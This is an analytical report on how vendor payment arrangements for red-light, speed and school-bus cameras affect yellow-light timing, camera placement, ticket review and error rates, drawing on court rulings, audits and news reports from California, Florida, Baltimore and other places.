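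The state's method may help explain the disagreement. Its engineers set the length of a yellow in seconds by dividing the speed limit by ten and rounding up to a whole number. A 45 mph limit gives 5 seconds, which is enough under the standard formula for traffic moving at up to 55 mph, but a 40 mph limit gives 4 seconds, which is enough only up to 41 mph. An engineer who used actual speeds instead of the speed limit could therefore find a yellow too short even though it followed the state's rule.

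Drivers also sued the vendors. American Traffic Solutions agreed to a $4.2 million settlement covering 18 towns, without admitting wrongdoing. The lawsuit claimed that the yellow-light times were set without accounting for average speeds, according to Claims Journal (2013). WHYY's *Red-light camera settlement offered in N.J* put the number of eligible drivers at nearly 500,000 and the minimum payment at $8.50, a tenth of the $85 ticket. If all of them had claimed the minimum, they would have used up the whole fund.

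Redflex proposed a settlement for drivers in five other towns. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Red-light camera firm set to settle N.J. lawsuit* (2014) reports the drivers' claim that the yellow lights were short by tenths of a second because nobody had checked them as often as state law required. The drivers were alleging neglect, not deliberate shortening. Each town negotiated its own vendor contract, and the transport department's report does not cover how the towns paid, so we cannot tell from the New Jersey case whether the pay formula made a difference.

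### Florida's change of rule

Florida is the clearest case of public engineers shortening yellows. The state transport department had instructed them in its manual to base yellow times on the posted limit or the 85th percentile speed, "whichever is greater". WTSP found that the department removed those three words in 2011, which allowed engineers to use the limit even where most traffic was faster. Florida House staff found the old wording still in the manual that September, so the change probably came late in the year.

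WTSP reported that the new rule could shorten the minimum yellow by up to a second. The standard formula gives a one-second reduction only when the 85th percentile speed is almost 14 mph above the limit. When it is 5 mph above, the reduction is a little under 0.4 seconds.

The new rule permitted shorter yellows but did not require them. Emails obtained by WTSP show that state engineers nevertheless told Pasco County in February 2012 to cut the yellows on US Highway 19 from 4.5 to 4.3 seconds. Mark Wilson, a state traffic engineer, told the station that the engineer responsible had misunderstood the new figures, which were only minimums. WTSP found that other local governments had also shortened yellows, typically at intersections and on roads with cameras. Some had to lengthen theirs because they were below even the new minimum.

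One Pasco County driver ticketed on US 19 thought the short yellows were cheating people, but she had entered the intersection about half a second after the light turned red. She would still have been ticketed if the yellow had lasted 0.2 seconds longer. Cutting the yellow by 0.2 seconds would have affected only drivers who missed the light by less than that.

The evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence on timing, and it doesn't show that the engineers changed the manual to raise revenue. Wilson said the department had only been aligning its wording with federal guidelines and received no money from camera fines. WTSP countered that the old wording already met those guidelines. The state as a whole, however, took $83 of each $158 camera fine, and the local government kept $75. During the 2011 legislative session, state forecasters estimated that a bill requiring longer yellows would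 cost the state $49.7 million a year and local governments $37.3 million.

Per-ticket pay cannot explain the change, because Florida law (*Fla. Stat. 316.0083*) forbids paying a vendor according to the number of violations its cameras detect. Vendors could still lose money when tickets fell, as they could under Tallahassee's cost-neutral contract, but WTSP produced no evidence that a vendor had asked for the new wording.

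Florida partly reversed course in June 2013, announcing that it would add 0.4 seconds to its yellow lights, starting at intersections with cameras, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Florida to Increase Time Duration of Yellow Lights* (2013). WFTV's *Some Orange County yellow lights to last longer* reported that the yellow rose from 4.7 to 5.1 seconds at a 50 mph limit.

The extra time came from assuming a reaction time of 1.4 seconds instead of 1. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Traffic Infraction Detector Placement and Installation Specs* (2015) still used the posted limit as the approach speed. On a 45 mph road with an 85th percentile speed of 55 mph, the minimum yellow would have been about 5 seconds under the original rule, 4.3 after the 2011 change and 4.7 after the reversal.

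### Vendors' influence on contracts and laws

A vendor that does not control the traffic signals can still try to keep yellow lights short. Madsen and Baxandall found contracts in four California cities (Bell Gardens, Citrus Heights, Corona and Hawthorne) that could penalise the city financially if its engineers lengthened the yellow at a camera intersection. These clauses protected the vendor against a fall in tickets. They did not let the vendor shorten yellows, but they gave the city a reason not to lengthen short ones.

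Vendors also employed nearly 40 lobbyists in Florida in 2011. According to Madsen and Baxandall, one of the lobbyists' aims was to defeat a bill for longer yellow lights. The version before the Florida House that October would have required yellows of at least 5 seconds where the speed limit was 45 mph. The formula gives 4.3 seconds there when it uses the posted speed.

Another attempt, in 2013, would have stopped cities from basing the length of yellow lights on the posted speed limit. WTSP reported that Jeff Clemens, a state senator who supported cameras, removed that main provision. The committee's version instead required yellows to follow the transport department's manual, which already used the posted limit. Clemens had received $1,000 in donations from American Traffic Solutions, which had spent more than $1 million on lobbying in the state. He argued that Florida should follow national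 standards and that drivers would soon get used to longer yellows. A $1,000 donation is weak evidence that the company changed his mind, but its lobbying shows that it cared about the outcome.

### How often a vendor was responsible

The California State Auditor's *Red Light Camera Programs* (2002) examined seven local governments and found that they generally kept to the state's required yellow times, although it criticised their supervision of vendors. In choosing the seven, the auditor favoured programmes with the most cameras or the longest history, and included customers of all three main vendors. Only two, San Diego and Oxnard, had made significant revenue from their cameras.

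The audit is good evidence against widespread use of illegally short yellow lights in California at the time. It is weaker evidence that cities didn't shorten their yellows, because a city can shorten a yellow that is longer than the legal minimum and still comply. Florida's engineers did this when they told Pasco County to cut yellow time from 4.5 to 4.3 seconds.

No vendor is shown to have shortened a yellow light in Chicago, New Jersey or Florida. The Fines and Fees Justice Center, which reviewed contracts from 17 jurisdictions, recommends that every contract forbid vendors from changing yellow times, but it does not name a city where a vendor has done so. Public officials made the documented changes. Florida's engineers shortened yellows, and Chicago's transport department relaxed its ticketing rule.

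Chicago paid flat fees and Florida banned payment by the number of violations, so these cases can't show what a vendor paid per ticket would have done. They do show that yellow lights can get shorter and doubtful tickets can increase without a per-ticket fee.

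## Vendor control over review and camera placement

A vendor can raise its ticket count without altering the traffic signals by recommending intersections where many drivers run the light, placing the sensors, and deciding which images the police see. It can also make approval so easy that an officer hardly looks at the images.

Different kinds of bad tickets need different remedies. Some are wrong because the driver broke no law, and back-checking a sample would reveal them. Others are correct but trivial, such as a ticket for rolling slowly round an empty corner on red. These would all pass a back-check, so the city has to change its rules or move the camera. An official may also approve tickets without really examining them, and although most of those tickets may be right, nobody would notice the wrong ones.

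### San Diego's $70 tickets

In 1998 San Diego hired a company that later became part of Lockheed Martin to install red-light cameras. For each citation, the vendor received $70 or half of what the city collected, whichever was less. The full ticket cost the driver $271, according to Automotive Fleet's *Traffic Cameras Spur Method-of-Payment Controversy* (2002).

A group of ticketed drivers challenged the programme, and Judge Ronald Styn heard seven days of testimony. His August ruling, *San Diego Motion to Dismiss* (Styn 2001), describes the city's limited role. The city helped choose the intersections, set the criteria for a violation and controlled the yellow lights. The vendor installed and calibrated the cameras, developed the film and decided which photographs showed a violation, and nobody at the city reviewed the cases the vendor rejected.

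When the vendor decided that a driver should get a ticket, it printed the citation, including the signature of the police sergeant in charge, before sending it to the police. An officer then looked at the photographs and stamped an identification number below the sergeant's name.

This review let some doubtful tickets through. One officer testified that when the driver and the registered owner were clearly of different sexes, he would issue the citation even if he was 95 per cent sure they were different people, because he was not 100 per cent certain. California holds the driver responsible, so most of these tickets probably went to the wrong person. The police had stopped the practice by the time of the ruling, over the officer's objection.

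The vendor had also moved the sensor loops at three intersections without telling the police. The city shut down all its cameras in June 2001 after it found out.

A loop's position can decide who gets photographed. At 30 mph, a car covers 10 feet in 0.23 seconds. If a vendor moves the loop 10 feet deeper into the intersection, a car that crosses the stop line 0.1 seconds before the light turns red will reach the loop 0.13 seconds after the change. The camera may then photograph a driver who entered legally, unless it is set to wait a moment after the light changes. A careful reviewer should notice that the car is already past the line in the first photograph, but in San Diego the first reviewer worked for the vendor.

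State law allowed only a government agency to operate the cameras, so it was enough for Styn that the city had not known about the moves. He did not decide whether they had produced wrong tickets. He rejected the drivers' constitutional claims because the police still had the final say over whom to prosecute, but he found the evidence "so untrustworthy and unreliable" that courts should not admit it.

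The vendor's pay was part of Styn's reasoning. He thought a company that evaluates evidence should be neutral, but this one earned money only if the driver was convicted and paid. In *San Diego Final Court Ruling* (Styn 2001), the brief September order that excluded the evidence, he saw no difference between paying a company this way and paying an individual. The order disposed of 292 tickets from a system of 19 intersections, according to The Washington Times (2001). Styn relied on both the fee and the lack of supervision, so his rulings do not show whether he would have excluded the evidence for the fee alone.

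### The drivers' lawsuits for refunds

Drivers from San Diego and elsewhere also sued for their money back. ACS, which by then owned the camera business, won at trial in 2006, and a state appeals court upheld the result two years later.

In *In Re Red Light Photo Enforcement Cases*, McConnell (2008) considered a different question from Styn's, which was whether per-ticket contracts were void because they tended to obstruct justice. The court concluded that they were not, because the police made the final decision on every ticket and courts could review contested ones. The vendor's witnesses also testified only about how the equipment worked, and left it to the police to say whether a driver had run the light.

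ACS had an innocent explanation for moving its loops. The city's traffic-signal loops were interfering with them, and the cameras had locked up and stopped taking photographs. The city's traffic engineers approved moving the loops away from the interference, though a former ACS manager admitted that she should have told the police too. Because ACS was paid per ticket, it had a good reason to repair cameras that were earning nothing, a reason Redflex lacked when its sensor broke in Chicago.

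The drivers pointed to other mistakes. In Beverly Hills, four of the eight cameras had the wrong time for about four and a half months because a technician had not adjusted them for daylight saving time. At an intersection in Los Angeles County, the camera took its photographs half a second before the yellow ended. ACS blamed a change the county had made to the signal, but still had to return its fees on the citations that courts dismissed.

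McConnell treated these as human errors that could also happen under a flat fee, and saw no evidence that ACS had caused them in order to increase its revenue. That reasonably answers the charge of deliberate cheating, but it is less convincing about carelessness, which per-ticket pay also rewards.

McConnell's "ultimate test" was whether per-ticket contracts had produced more citations than flat-fee ones, and the drivers had no evidence that they had. Because the drivers had the burden of proof, this lack of evidence does not show that the two kinds of contract produced the same number of citations. A simple count would have meant little anyway, since some cities have busier intersections or stricter rules than others.

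ACS had better evidence about its staff. It processed violations the same way under both kinds of contract, set no ticket quotas and did not base anyone's pay on the number of citations. Its director of engineering did not know which cities paid per ticket. A pay formula can influence image reviewers only if the company passes the incentive on to them, and ACS apparently did not. But managers who negotiated contracts and proposed camera sites knew the formula.

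The cities had wanted per-ticket pay to limit their financial risk and give the vendor a reason to work promptly and properly. ACS had asked for flat fees, which it considered more reliably profitable, and said it lost money on the per-ticket contracts after expenses.

San Diego restarted its cameras after the 2001 ruling, paying the vendor a flat monthly fee. At first, drivers were not ticketed if they entered the intersection within half a second of the light turning red. In 2006 the city council cut this grace period to a tenth of a second. The City of San Diego's *Red Light Photo Enforcement Program* (2007) gives safety as the reason, because violations had not fallen in the first three years. The city's budget analyst added that the programme was now close to paying for itself.

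A driver who enters 0.3 seconds late has broken the law, but whether the violation is trivial depends on whether such drivers cause crashes. Red-light crashes fell by 62 per cent at the camera sites after the change, and by 12 per cent across the city. Only about ten intersections had cameras, so a few crashes could have changed the 62 per cent figure a great deal. Whatever the council's motive, the vendor's fee did not depend on the extra tickets.

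### Dangerous intersections and productive ones

A vendor paid per ticket wants cameras where drivers often run the light, while a city concerned with safety wants them where running the light causes crashes. These are often, but not always, the same places.

The City of Los Angeles gave ACS a list of about 800 intersections with the most accidents and asked it to choose 16. ACS filmed about 150 of the listed intersections to count how many drivers ran the light each hour. It told the city in a memorandum that success depended on the $60 it earned for each paid citation and on "productive approaches", meaning ones that balanced safety and revenue for both sides. The city and ACS disagreed over some sites, but the city had the final say, and some cameras went to intersections with few violations.

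ACS argued that it made sense to put cameras where many people broke the law, because they could deter the most violations there. The city's list also limited the harm, since every site on it had a bad accident record. San Francisco went further by using crash and injury figures to choose the intersections itself, and ACS advised only on whether the equipment would fit.

Public officials, too, sometimes chose sites where the safety case for a camera was weak. The California State Auditor examined seven local governments in 2002 and found that 5 of San Diego's 19 camera intersections, 3 of Sacramento's 11 and 1 of Oxnard's 11 were not among the most dangerous in their cities. San Diego said that it had also used older accident data and suggestions from police and residents. Oxnard wanted to cover the whole city. In Sacramento, the vendor had filmed the three intersections for a day and found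 many violations.

Los Angeles County's own programme is the clearest case of choosing a camera site for money. Staff said they had picked a fifth intersection for its accidents and revenue potential. When the auditor asked for supporting data, the only figure they could supply was an extra $300,000 a year in revenue. The intersection had 6 red-light crashes in five years, compared with 16 to 30 at each of the county's other camera sites.

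### Weak supervision in California

The auditor looked for checks on vendors, including visits to the vendor's offices, written rules for screening images, regular inspections of the intersections, and a way to make sure that the vendor mailed only approved tickets. None of the seven governments had all of these checks when the audit began. Three had each visited their vendor's offices once.

Los Angeles County and San Diego had not given their vendors written screening rules. The county's vendor wrote its own and gave them to one of the highway patrol offices that approved the tickets. The county said it used no grace period, but the vendor's rules allowed a tenth of a second. A private company had changed the point at which the county enforced the law, though the change favoured drivers and so is hardly evidence of greed.

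In March 2002 a driver told San Francisco police that he had received a ticket that an officer had already dismissed. The police checked the citations the vendor had mailed over the previous 15 months and found 21 more that lacked an officer's signature or date. That is a small number, but the police looked only because someone complained. Regularly comparing the number of tickets approved with the number mailed would have caught the problem without a complaint.

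Fremont and Long Beach relied on software that required an officer's password for each approval. The auditor pointed out that the vendors had supplied the software and could, in principle, alter it.

Sacramento News & Review's *Red light, green cash* describes ACS staff working with "little or no supervision" and earning $87 for each conviction. The auditor, however, found that Sacramento had hired an engineering firm to inspect its camera intersections every quarter, including the loops that triggered the cameras. In its first two reports, the firm found the cameras working properly. But the city had no check on what the vendor mailed, and disagreed with the auditor that it needed one.

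The audit found opportunities for abuse but only a few actual errors. It also found that red-light crashes fell by 3 to 21 per cent in five of the six places with enough data, so a poorly supervised programme could still improve safety.

### Baltimore's withheld audit

Unlike the California cases, Baltimore's speed cameras have an outside estimate of how many tickets were wrong. In 2012 the *Baltimore Sun* documented false speed readings at seven of the 83 cameras Xerox operated for the city. City officials said the error rate was below a quarter of 1 per cent. Xerox then reported a rate of 5.2 per cent at five cameras, which it switched off.

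The city hired a consultant, URS, to check Xerox's work. URS examined nearly 1,000 tickets that 37 of the cameras issued on a randomly chosen day in 2012. It judged more than 10 per cent of them wrong and another 26 per cent questionable. The city received the findings in April 2013 but did not publish them. The *Sun* made them public the following January in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014).

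The city had issued roughly 700,000 speed-camera tickets in the 2012 financial year, at $40 each. If a tenth were wrong, drivers would have received 70,000 false tickets worth $2.8 million. This estimate is rough because URS looked at one day and fewer than half of the cameras. URS found an error rate of 58 per cent for one camera, but its figures for individual cameras are even less certain, because the sample averaged only about 27 tickets per camera.

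The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the audit inconclusive and said that the city had acted quickly, cancelling wrong tickets and refunding drivers. Officials told the *Sun* that they had shut down the cameras within a week of reviewing the findings. They refused to release the audit because of a confidential settlement in which the city paid Xerox $2.3 million for outstanding invoices. Drivers therefore could not use the audit to contest tickets.

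CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014) called the affair a lesson in bad government contracting. URS's figures can't show how much the contract was to blame. Thirteen cameras had error rates of 10 per cent or more and twelve had no errors, which suggests that particular cameras or locations were at fault, not just careless reviewers. Replacing the vendor did not solve the problem. Brekford took over in January 2013 but had to stop after about three months, and URS found preventable errors when it monitored tests of the new system that summer.

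### Who decides that a driver broke the law in Florida

Florida law bans payment by the number of violations, and the dispute there was about vendor control. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), Eric Arem challenged a $158 ticket that American Traffic Solutions had mailed for the city of Hollywood. The vendor screened the images, and an officer approved tickets from those the vendor forwarded. Rumberger's *New Red Light Camera Case Stops More than Just Traffic*, a law firm's account, says that the appeals court first sided with the city and then reversed itself that October.

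The judges objected that the vendor had "unfettered discretion" to choose which images to forward to the officer. In their view, the vendor was deciding whether a violation had occurred in the cases the officer never saw, and the city had no authority to hand over that decision.

Another Florida appeals court reached the opposite result in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (Logue, 2016), distinguishing the two cases partly by the wording of the contract. An older version, which the *Arem* judges had relied on, required the vendor to decide whether an image met the legal requirements and to stop processing it if it didn't. In 2010, Aventura replaced that version with one instructing the vendor to hold back only images that "clearly fail to establish" a violation.

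Logue set four conditions for lawful screening:

- The contract and the city's guidelines leave the vendor almost no discretion.
- The vendor sends all close calls to the police.
- An officer decides whether there is probable cause for a ticket.
- That officer is identifiable and conducts a full professional review, without simply accepting the vendor's view.

The second condition protects against missed violations, and the fourth protects against officers approving images without scrutiny. But a vendor following the second condition sends officers more images that are doubtful, which lengthens their queue and makes the fourth condition harder to meet.

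Aventura's guidelines also excluded some trivial cases. Florida law bars tickets for careful right turns on red where such turns are legal. The city told its vendor to forward a right turn if the driver had not stopped and was travelling at more than 15 mph. A sensor could measure the speed, so this threshold left little to the vendor's judgement.

The Florida Supreme Court settled the conflict in May 2018 (WUSF, 2018). Jimenez argued that a vendor should only check whether images were complete and usable. The court disagreed and upheld Aventura's arrangement, in which the vendor followed the city's written guidelines. It disapproved *Arem* to the extent the two rulings conflicted.

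The court approved Logue's result but did not repeat all four conditions in its holding. It required a trained officer to decide, without saying how thorough the officer's review had to be. If officers approve nearly everything, the approval rate alone cannot show whether the city has an excellent vendor or an inattentive police department.

### Contracts that discourage rejection

A vendor can also influence the official review by making rejections expensive. Madsen and Baxandall describe a contract in Walnut, California, that could penalise the city if it waived more than 10 per cent of the violations the vendor forwarded.

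If a vendor under such a contract forwarded 1,000 cases and the city's officers were as strict as Aventura's, they would reject 300 to 350, but the limit is 100. To avoid the penalty, the city would have to approve at least 200 tickets its officers would otherwise reject, or persuade the vendor to send fewer weak cases. The vendor has no reason to send fewer, because the penalty falls on the city.

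Such a clause has a legitimate purpose, which is to protect the vendor from losing money when the city waives clear violations for political reasons after the vendor has paid to find and process them. A narrower clause could do this too. It would count only rejected cases that plainly met the agreed rules, as judged by someone other than the vendor. A limit on all rejections discourages the police from catching the vendor's mistakes, which is the opposite of the effect of charging the vendor for each image an officer rejects.

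### School-bus cameras

Some of the same problems have reappeared on school buses. BusPatrol, a Virginia company, fits buses with AI cameras that detect drivers who pass a bus while its stop sign is out. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the police review the footage and decide whether to fine the driver, and BusPatrol mails the $250 ticket. The company has issued more than 375,000 tickets there, worth $92 million, according to Axios' *The latest in the automated traffic camera wars* (2026).

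BusPatrol often receives a share of the fines. In Rockland County, New York, a county spokesperson said that most of the revenue was split 55–45 in the company's favour. Rockland County Business Journal's *Nearly 90 Percent Of Contested BusPatrol Tickets Were Dismissed in 2024* found that a report to the state differed from this account. On a $250 fine, a 55 per cent share would be $137.50, nearly twice what San Diego's vendor earned per ticket in 2001.

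Rockland County's 90 per cent dismissal rate for contested tickets suggests that the review before mailing let through many tickets that could not survive a challenge. It does not show that 90 per cent of all tickets were wrong, because drivers are more likely to contest a ticket if they have a good defence, and a court may dismiss a case over poor evidence or paperwork even if the driver passed the bus. Tickets that drivers paid without contesting got no second review.

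BusPatrol says its cameras help reduce dangerous driving at no cost to cities. *The AI School Bus Camera Company Blanketing America in Tickets* (Duncan, 2026) disputes this claim using public records. Montgomery County issued 36 citations per active camera in 2020 and 34 in 2025. One stop on a six-lane road in Silver Spring has produced more than 11,500 tickets over the past decade. Axios reports that the county has not improved the road design, which it could do without BusPatrol. If the county fixes such a road, both the county and a company with a share of the fines lose revenue.

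Suffolk County, New York, has issued both wrong tickets and arguably trivial ones. Jim Vennard, an engineer from Missouri, received a $250 ticket for passing a bus in a Suffolk community he said he had never visited. Newsday reported the county had issued it by mistake and later dismissed it. Other drivers complained that they could hardly reach anyone at the county or BusPatrol to discuss their tickets.

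A separate Newsday investigation found that more than 70 per cent of Suffolk's bus-camera tickets in 2023, about 60,000, came from streets that pupils do not cross to reach the bus. The risk there is presumably lower than on streets that children have to cross, though passing a bus can still be illegal and a child might run into the road. The fine is the same on both, so a company paid by the ticket has no financial reason to prefer the more dangerous streets.

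The county's supervision was also weak. A county audit reported by Newsday found that Suffolk's traffic agency had failed to bill BusPatrol for administrative costs the company owed. BusPatrol paid $358,331 a week after the county comptroller notified it.

Florida drivers do not have to stop for a school bus on the other side of a raised median. In Miami-Dade County, where BusPatrol began issuing tickets in 2024, the *Miami Herald* and *The Tributary*, a Jacksonville news organisation, found that drivers were getting tickets for not stopping in that situation. The tickets had passed through the sheriff's office, which state law required to review the footage, and drivers had trouble contesting them. The school superintendent ordered changes to the review process on the day the investigation appeared, the *Miami Herald* reported. Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz suspended her office's review in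 April 2025, which stopped the programme.

A judge had separately thrown out 5,400 contested violations that spring because of faulty paperwork. Some notices showed too low a fine, and others had the wrong ticket number. These errors do not show that the drivers had passed the bus legally. In February 2026, the Miami Herald's *Audit* reported a school-system audit's finding that nobody had told the drivers they had won. BusPatrol replied that it had been waiting for instructions from the government bodies involved and would send notices if they asked.

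The same audit found more than 40,000 uncontested violations that nobody had converted into court citations. Florida law requires the citations within a year, so the school system could lose nearly $10 million in fines. BusPatrol said it had delayed at first to give drivers time to get used to the cameras.

Thousands of the older tickets were still stalled in court in February. The school system had announced that the sheriff's office would help process them, but the sheriff's office said there was no agreement and that it was waiting for a formal proposal.

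## Bans on per-ticket pay and the contracts that replaced them

Per-ticket pay lets a city start a camera programme without buying cameras. The vendor pays for the equipment and earns the money back from fines, so it bears the loss if few drivers run the light. This arrangement appeals to cities with tight budgets, but vendors did not always want it. In Los Angeles, the vendor demanded an end to per-ticket pay two years before California's ban took effect.

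### Los Angeles and the quiet intersections

Los Angeles paid its vendor, ACS, $60 for each $271 ticket that a driver paid. ACS paid for the equipment, which cost about $80,000 per intersection, according to Automotive Fleet's *Fee Dispute Halts Red-Light Camera Program in L.A* (2001), which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. An intersection had to produce about 1,333 paid tickets to cover its equipment, before any running costs.

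Some of the intersections on the police department's list of accident sites had only three or four violations in eight hours of video. Fewer than half of all violations led to fines, mainly because many photographs did not clearly show both the driver's face and the licence plate. If a camera at one of these sites recorded six violations a day and three led to paid tickets, ACS would earn $180 a day and recover its $80,000 equipment cost in about 15 months. If violations then fell by 61 per cent, as they did at one group of New Jersey intersections, ACS would earn about $70 a day, and recovering the full cost at that rate would take more than three years.

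John Murray, a senior manager at ACS, told a city council committee that there would have been "no way to recapture the capital costs" at such sites. His claim may be too strong for a contract lasting several years, but the sites were clearly poor investments.

The contract called for cameras at 16 intersections by 1 August 2001. In November only eight had them. ACS had stopped the programme and was insisting on a flat fee. Jack Weiss, a councilman, told the company that its economic decisions were "usurping our ability to make intersections safer".

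Murray said that under a flat fee ACS would let the police put the cameras anywhere they wanted, because it would no longer need many violators. He also thought a flat fee might be easier to defend in court, since a San Diego judge had recently thrown out hundreds of tickets partly because of how the vendor was paid. ACS was negotiating for a flat fee, so it had a reason to stress the old fee's drawbacks. Still, its managers were admitting that the pay formula affected where they put cameras, and the company's behaviour matched what they said.

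Per-ticket pay gave ACS one useful incentive, which was to take better photographs. About half of its photographs were unusable, and it earned nothing from those.

It gave ACS much less reason to worry about wrong tickets. Drivers contested about 3 per cent of the cases that survived the first screening, and the city won about 78 per cent of those. Out of 1,000 tickets, drivers would contest 30 and win about seven. If every other driver paid, ACS would lose roughly $400 of a possible $60,000 in fees.

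### The words of California's ban

California's legislature responded to the San Diego ruling by banning per-ticket pay. Under *Section 21455.5* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), a camera supplier's contract may not provide for pay "based on the number of citations generated" or for a share of the revenue. The ban covers contracts signed since the start of 2004, and older ones once the parties renew, extend or amend them.

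The section also bars a city from considering revenue, beyond what it needs to recover its costs, when deciding whether to install or operate cameras. For every system installed since 2013, the city must formally find that the location needs a camera for safety reasons. Los Angeles County could not have met that requirement for the camera site it had supported with only a revenue estimate.

However the supplier is paid, the city itself must write the rules for screening violations, set the guidelines for choosing sites, oversee signal timing, and make sure that drivers receive only citations the police have approved. It can hire the supplier to install, calibrate and inspect the equipment if it keeps overall control. These requirements address several weaknesses the state auditor found in 2002, and they would be useful even if the supplier had no financial interest in tickets.

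The section does not specify what happens when a contract breaks the ban, so drivers had to raise the question in individual ticket cases.

### How cost-neutral contracts brought ticket volume back

Many cities still wanted a guarantee that cameras would not cost them money, so they adopted cost-neutral contracts. Under these contracts, the city pays a flat fee that it can defer or reduce when fines do not cover it.

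San Mateo's contract with Redflex capped the company's total pay over twelve months at the city's share of the fines for that period. Redflex agreed to "absorb, eliminate, or reimburse" any excess. TheNewspaper.com's *California Cities Violate Flat Rate Contract Law* reports that Redflex took 20 per cent off the city's bill for August 2005. TheNewspaper.com opposes traffic cameras, and it relied on an invoice obtained by another website, Highwayrobbery.net. The discount shows that the clause affected what Redflex earned, but not that Redflex issued more tickets in response.

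In an invented example, a city keeps $140 of each fine and owes its vendor $5,600 a month, so it needs 40 paid tickets to cover the fee. The table shows how strong the incentive can be by comparing the vendor's monthly income under this contract and two alternatives.

| Paid tickets in the month | Flat fee | $70 a ticket | Cost-neutral fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5,600 | $1,400 | $2,800 |
| 30 | $5,600 | $2,100 | $4,200 |
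| 60 | $5,600 | $4,200 | $5,600 |
| 100 | $5,600 | $7,000 | $5,600 |

Below 40 tickets, each extra ticket earns the vendor $140 under the cost-neutral contract, twice as much as under the per-ticket contract. Above 40, an extra ticket earns it nothing, unless the city still owes money from earlier months. The vendor's incentive to issue more tickets is therefore strongest at intersections where few drivers run the light, including those where drivers have learned to stop because of the camera.

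The arrangement suits a city because the city keeps all the revenue above the fee and the vendor absorbs any shortfall. The vendor doesn't earn more in good months, as it would under per-ticket pay. TheNewspaper.com counted at least 40 California cities with this arrangement in their contracts in late 2008 and at least 50 the following year, though part of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

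### Three rulings on the same clause

Fullerton hired Nestor Traffic Systems in January 2007 for a fixed fee. Nestor agreed to renegotiate the fee if it exceeded the programme's net revenue, and the fee could then fall but not rise above the original amount. A driver challenged her ticket, and the appellate division of the county court ruled for her in November 2008.

Judge Robert Moss wrote that the clause "indirectly ties fees to NTS to the amount of revenue generated". He did not need proof that the city had ever reduced a payment, because the possibility alone gave Nestor a reason to make sure revenue covered its fee. According to TheNewspaper.com's *California Appellate Court Declares Red Light Camera Contracts Illegal*, he held that the trial court should not have admitted the camera evidence, and he ordered that court to dismiss the citation. But the opinion was unpublished, so lawyers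 could not cite it as precedent.

San Mateo's contract came before the county's appellate judges in September 2009. Al Bullock had been convicted of an illegal right turn on red and fined $387, and his lawyer, Frank Iwama, used the same reasoning as the Fullerton ruling. The court's whole decision was the word "Reversed". TheNewspaper.com's *California: Another Appellate Court Strikes Down Cost Neutrality* treats this as a finding that the contract was illegal, which is a natural reading given Iwama's argument, but the court gave no reasons.

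In *People v. Daugherty* (Price 2011), the Napa court reached a different result and explained its reasoning at length. Napa owed Redflex a fixed monthly fee for each intersection, but never had to pay more than the cash it received from fines. Unpaid balances seemed to roll over to later months, subject to the same limit. Judge Diane Price pointed out that Redflex would never receive its full fee if the cameras produced only one citation a month, and concluded that the contract therefore broke the ban.

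Napa answered that the clause had never taken effect, because fines had far exceeded the fee in every month. If so, an extra ticket earned Redflex nothing, and the contract was a flat fee in practice. Price could not consider the claim because the city had not made it at trial. She added that she had to judge the contract as written, and that a large number of tickets did not show that they were proper. The last point is a good one, because a vendor that issued doubtful tickets to be sure of its fee would also bring in plenty of revenue.

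Price had at first ruled the camera evidence inadmissible, as Moss had in Fullerton. After a rehearing she changed her mind, because California law generally admits relevant evidence unless a statute or the constitution excludes it. Courts normally presume that a digital photograph is accurate, but the illegal contract gave Redflex a financial reason to manipulate its images, so the prosecution now had to prove that they were accurate.

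The prosecution managed this with one police officer, who described how the system worked and said that Redflex's staff only cropped and enlarged the images. He had also checked several violations himself, including one at the same intersection within a week of Melinda Daugherty's. Price called this evidence "fairly minimal", but the only evidence on the other side was that Redflex had an incentive. The video also clearly showed Daugherty driving through a light that had been red for some time, and her conviction stood.

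Under the Napa approach, a city that broke the ban risked little. It could keep the contract and only had to send a properly prepared officer to court when a driver raised the issue. The officer's review was a small second check, but the ruling gave cities a reason to do it.

### Newer rules on vendor pay

California added a second kind of red-light programme in 2025, under which drivers pay a civil penalty starting at $100 and get no points on their licence. California Vehicle Code *§ 21455.9* (2025) repeats the ban on per-ticket pay and extends it to companies that only maintain the equipment or process the tickets. The wording on pay is otherwise unchanged and does not mention cost neutrality, so whether the ban covers cost-neutrality clauses still depends on how judges read it.

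The new law is stricter with cities. A city may not shorten the yellow light after it installs a camera, and each notice must include an affidavit that the yellow light's timing follows the state's manual. The city must spend any revenue left after costs on traffic calming, such as speed humps and raised crosswalks, within three years, or the money goes to a state fund. It must also keep up its earlier spending on traffic calming, so that it can't use the fines to free up money for something else. The pay and job prospects of the examiners who hear drivers' objections may not depend on how many violations they uphold.

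The Bothell Municipal Code (2021), in Washington State, requires the city's contracts with camera vendors to base pay "only upon the value of the equipment and services". A discount for low ticket revenue is hard to reconcile with that rule, because a camera costs the same to supply whether or not drivers run the light.

Neither kind of rule fully settles how to cover handling costs. Printing, mailing and collecting a ticket costs money, and a vendor can reasonably ask to be paid for it. In 2026 staff in Northglenn, Colorado, asked their council to approve a speed-camera contract at $1,500 a month for each fixed camera, plus about $7 per citation for issuing, mailing, collection and court management (City of Northglenn, *CR 61 Verra Mobility Speed Enforcement Agreement*, 2026).

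If handling a citation costs the vendor $7, the vendor gains nothing from issuing another. If the true cost is $3, the vendor makes $4 on each, and the city has no easy way to find out what the true cost is. A city could instead pay the same amount for every image the vendor processes, whether or not the police approve it. The vendor would have no financial reason to want approvals, although it would still profit from a camera that went off too often.

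### Phoenix's $20 per paid ticket

Phoenix still pays its vendor partly by the ticket. The city brought back speed cameras in February 2026, after ending its last programme in 2019, and began issuing tickets in March. Its contract gives Verra Mobility $3,000 a month for each of 17 cameras and $20 for each ticket a driver pays, according to Phoenix New Times' *What to do if you get caught*. The camera fees total $612,000 a year.

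By 30 July the city had issued 65,371 citations and drivers had paid 7,657 of them, according to court data reported in Copper Courier's *How much do Phoenix speed camera tickets cost you?* At $20 per paid citation, Verra would earn about $153,000. Its monthly fees for the same four months totalled about $204,000, so the per-ticket fees would make up roughly 43 per cent of its pay. They averaged $2.34 per citation issued, a third of the handling charge proposed in Northglenn. The amount should rise, because more than 55,000 tickets were still unanswered or at an early stage.

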